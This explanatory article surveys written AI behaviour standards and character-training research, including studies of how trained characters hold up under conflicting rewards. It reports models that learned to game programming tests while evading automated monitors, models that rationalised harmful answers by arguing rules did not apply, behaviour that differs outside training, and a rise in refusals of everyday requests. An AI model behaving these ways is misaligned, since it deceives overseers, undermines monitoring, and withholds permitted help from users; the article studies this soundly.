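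Some defaults are easier to change than others. The model can adjust its tone or style to suit the context without being asked. Truthfulness and objectivity change only if a user or developer explicitly asks for something else, because OpenAI wants any such change to be visible. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, it should generally play along. By this standard, a model may become warmer during a distressing conversation, but it should not become less truthful unless asked.

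Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) also combines fixed limits with adjustable defaults. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change defaults within the bounds Anthropic sets, and users can change them further within what the operator allows. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that the company uses the constitution at several stages of training and has Claude use it to produce synthetic training data.

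These rules determine who may change a default during a conversation, while the company decides whether to change the standard itself. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves it. Public comments have also led to many revisions.

The best argument for a written standard is that people can check a model against it. Without one, an outsider who notices that a chatbot has become more flattering cannot tell whether the company intended the change. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible, so it can measure how far a model departs from the text.

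A published default describes how a developer wants a model to behave, which may not match what the model does. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

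### Training a character

Developers make a standard affect behaviour by using it to produce training data or rewards, which is called character training. The leading companies have not published their full methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed an open version in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

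A larger model received the constitution in its prompt and answered a range of questions in character. The researchers used DPO to train a small model to prefer these answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those as well. They did this with three small models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

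To test how deep the change went, researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a separate classifier to predict the character from the answers. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering the activations preserved the character better than prompting in two of the three models, and character training preserved it best on average.

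Maiya and colleagues also had the trained model continue conversations that began with an answer from the original, untrained model. Training on the reflections and self-conversations made the model more likely to return to its new character. The classifier's F1 score for identifying that character (1 is perfect) was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the additional training.

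These results show that the default had changed, but they are less clear evidence that the new default resists pressure. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic when told to be its real self is following the instruction, because sarcasm is now how it behaves when it isn't given a role.

The wording of a constitution seems to matter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends statements about who the model is rather than rules for particular situations. Under the persona selection model, "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the Assistant's whole character, while a rule like "Whenever X, I do Y" covers only one kind of case. The amount of training matters too, since a Gemma model in that study improved only after training on more than about 2 million tokens.

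Anthropic's experiments suggest that including reasons in training examples also helps. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the test, its average rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. Training on these answers, which explained the choice more fully, reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well after Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that final step, the rate was 19%.

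### Does the character last?

A few studies have put a trained character under pressure. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to show 15 written traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Each training conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and a comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

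The researchers then used a prompt that described both models as sources of bad medical guidance. On a set of health tests, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that asked for careful medical guidance raised both scores by about 0.09. So the training mainly weakened the effect of harmful prompts, not of prompts in general.

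Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on tests of health knowledge and of broader behaviour.

| Test | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

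The trained model learned most of the bad medical behaviour, but much less of it spread to other subjects. This is among the most direct evidence that training to a written standard can stabilise a default. However, the comparison model had been through no reinforcement learning, which is a serious weakness. The researchers acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

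Trait training also had a cost. The model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the model trained without the traits.

Anthropic trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then gave it reinforcement learning to test whether the effect would last. The model kept its advantage over one that had not seen the documents. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which is also a goal of the constitution, so the result only shows that the effect lasts through further training that agrees with the constitution.

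### When rewards contradict the rules

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied what happens when a model's rewards conflict with the rules it was taught. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They used all the main methods for this in turn: synthetic documents, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution. Afterwards they rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

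One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular format. Halfway through training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on other prompts kept the rate down to 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the slower change was not due to that rule.

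The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. When the character-trained models gave a harmful answer, 92% of the time they first argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because the request concerned "just a small weapon". The original model did so only 34% of the time. Neither putting the constitution back in the prompt nor starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it restored the refusals.

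The models could therefore reinterpret a written rule to justify a harmful answer. This could make bad behaviour harder to notice, because a justification can make the answer look considered. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks instead, the character-trained models learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

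The models kept some of the character. Those trained to cheat at programming still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in their training. Models rewarded for harmful answers hardly became more dishonest on a separate test, while the original model did.

Giving reasons for the rules made little difference here. One constitution contained only rules, another derived its rules from American interests, and a third said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. All three lost their effect to a similar extent. Anthropic's result was more encouraging, but Anthropic tested whether reasons help a model behave well in new situations, with no reward for behaving badly. American interests are also an unusual basis for a rule against harm, and a more convincing reason might have worked better.

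Earlier studies also had different results on how well the effects of training survive later training. Khursheed and colleagues cite one in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly during further reinforcement learning, and another in which a small share of conflicting examples erased what a model had learned from documents.

All of these experiments rewarded behaviour that a rule clearly prohibited, whereas an occasional goblin metaphor breaks no obvious rule. Describing the assistant's ordinary manner to the model might have made such a habit less likely to spread, but none of these studies tested a description against a harmless quirk that a reward favoured by accident.
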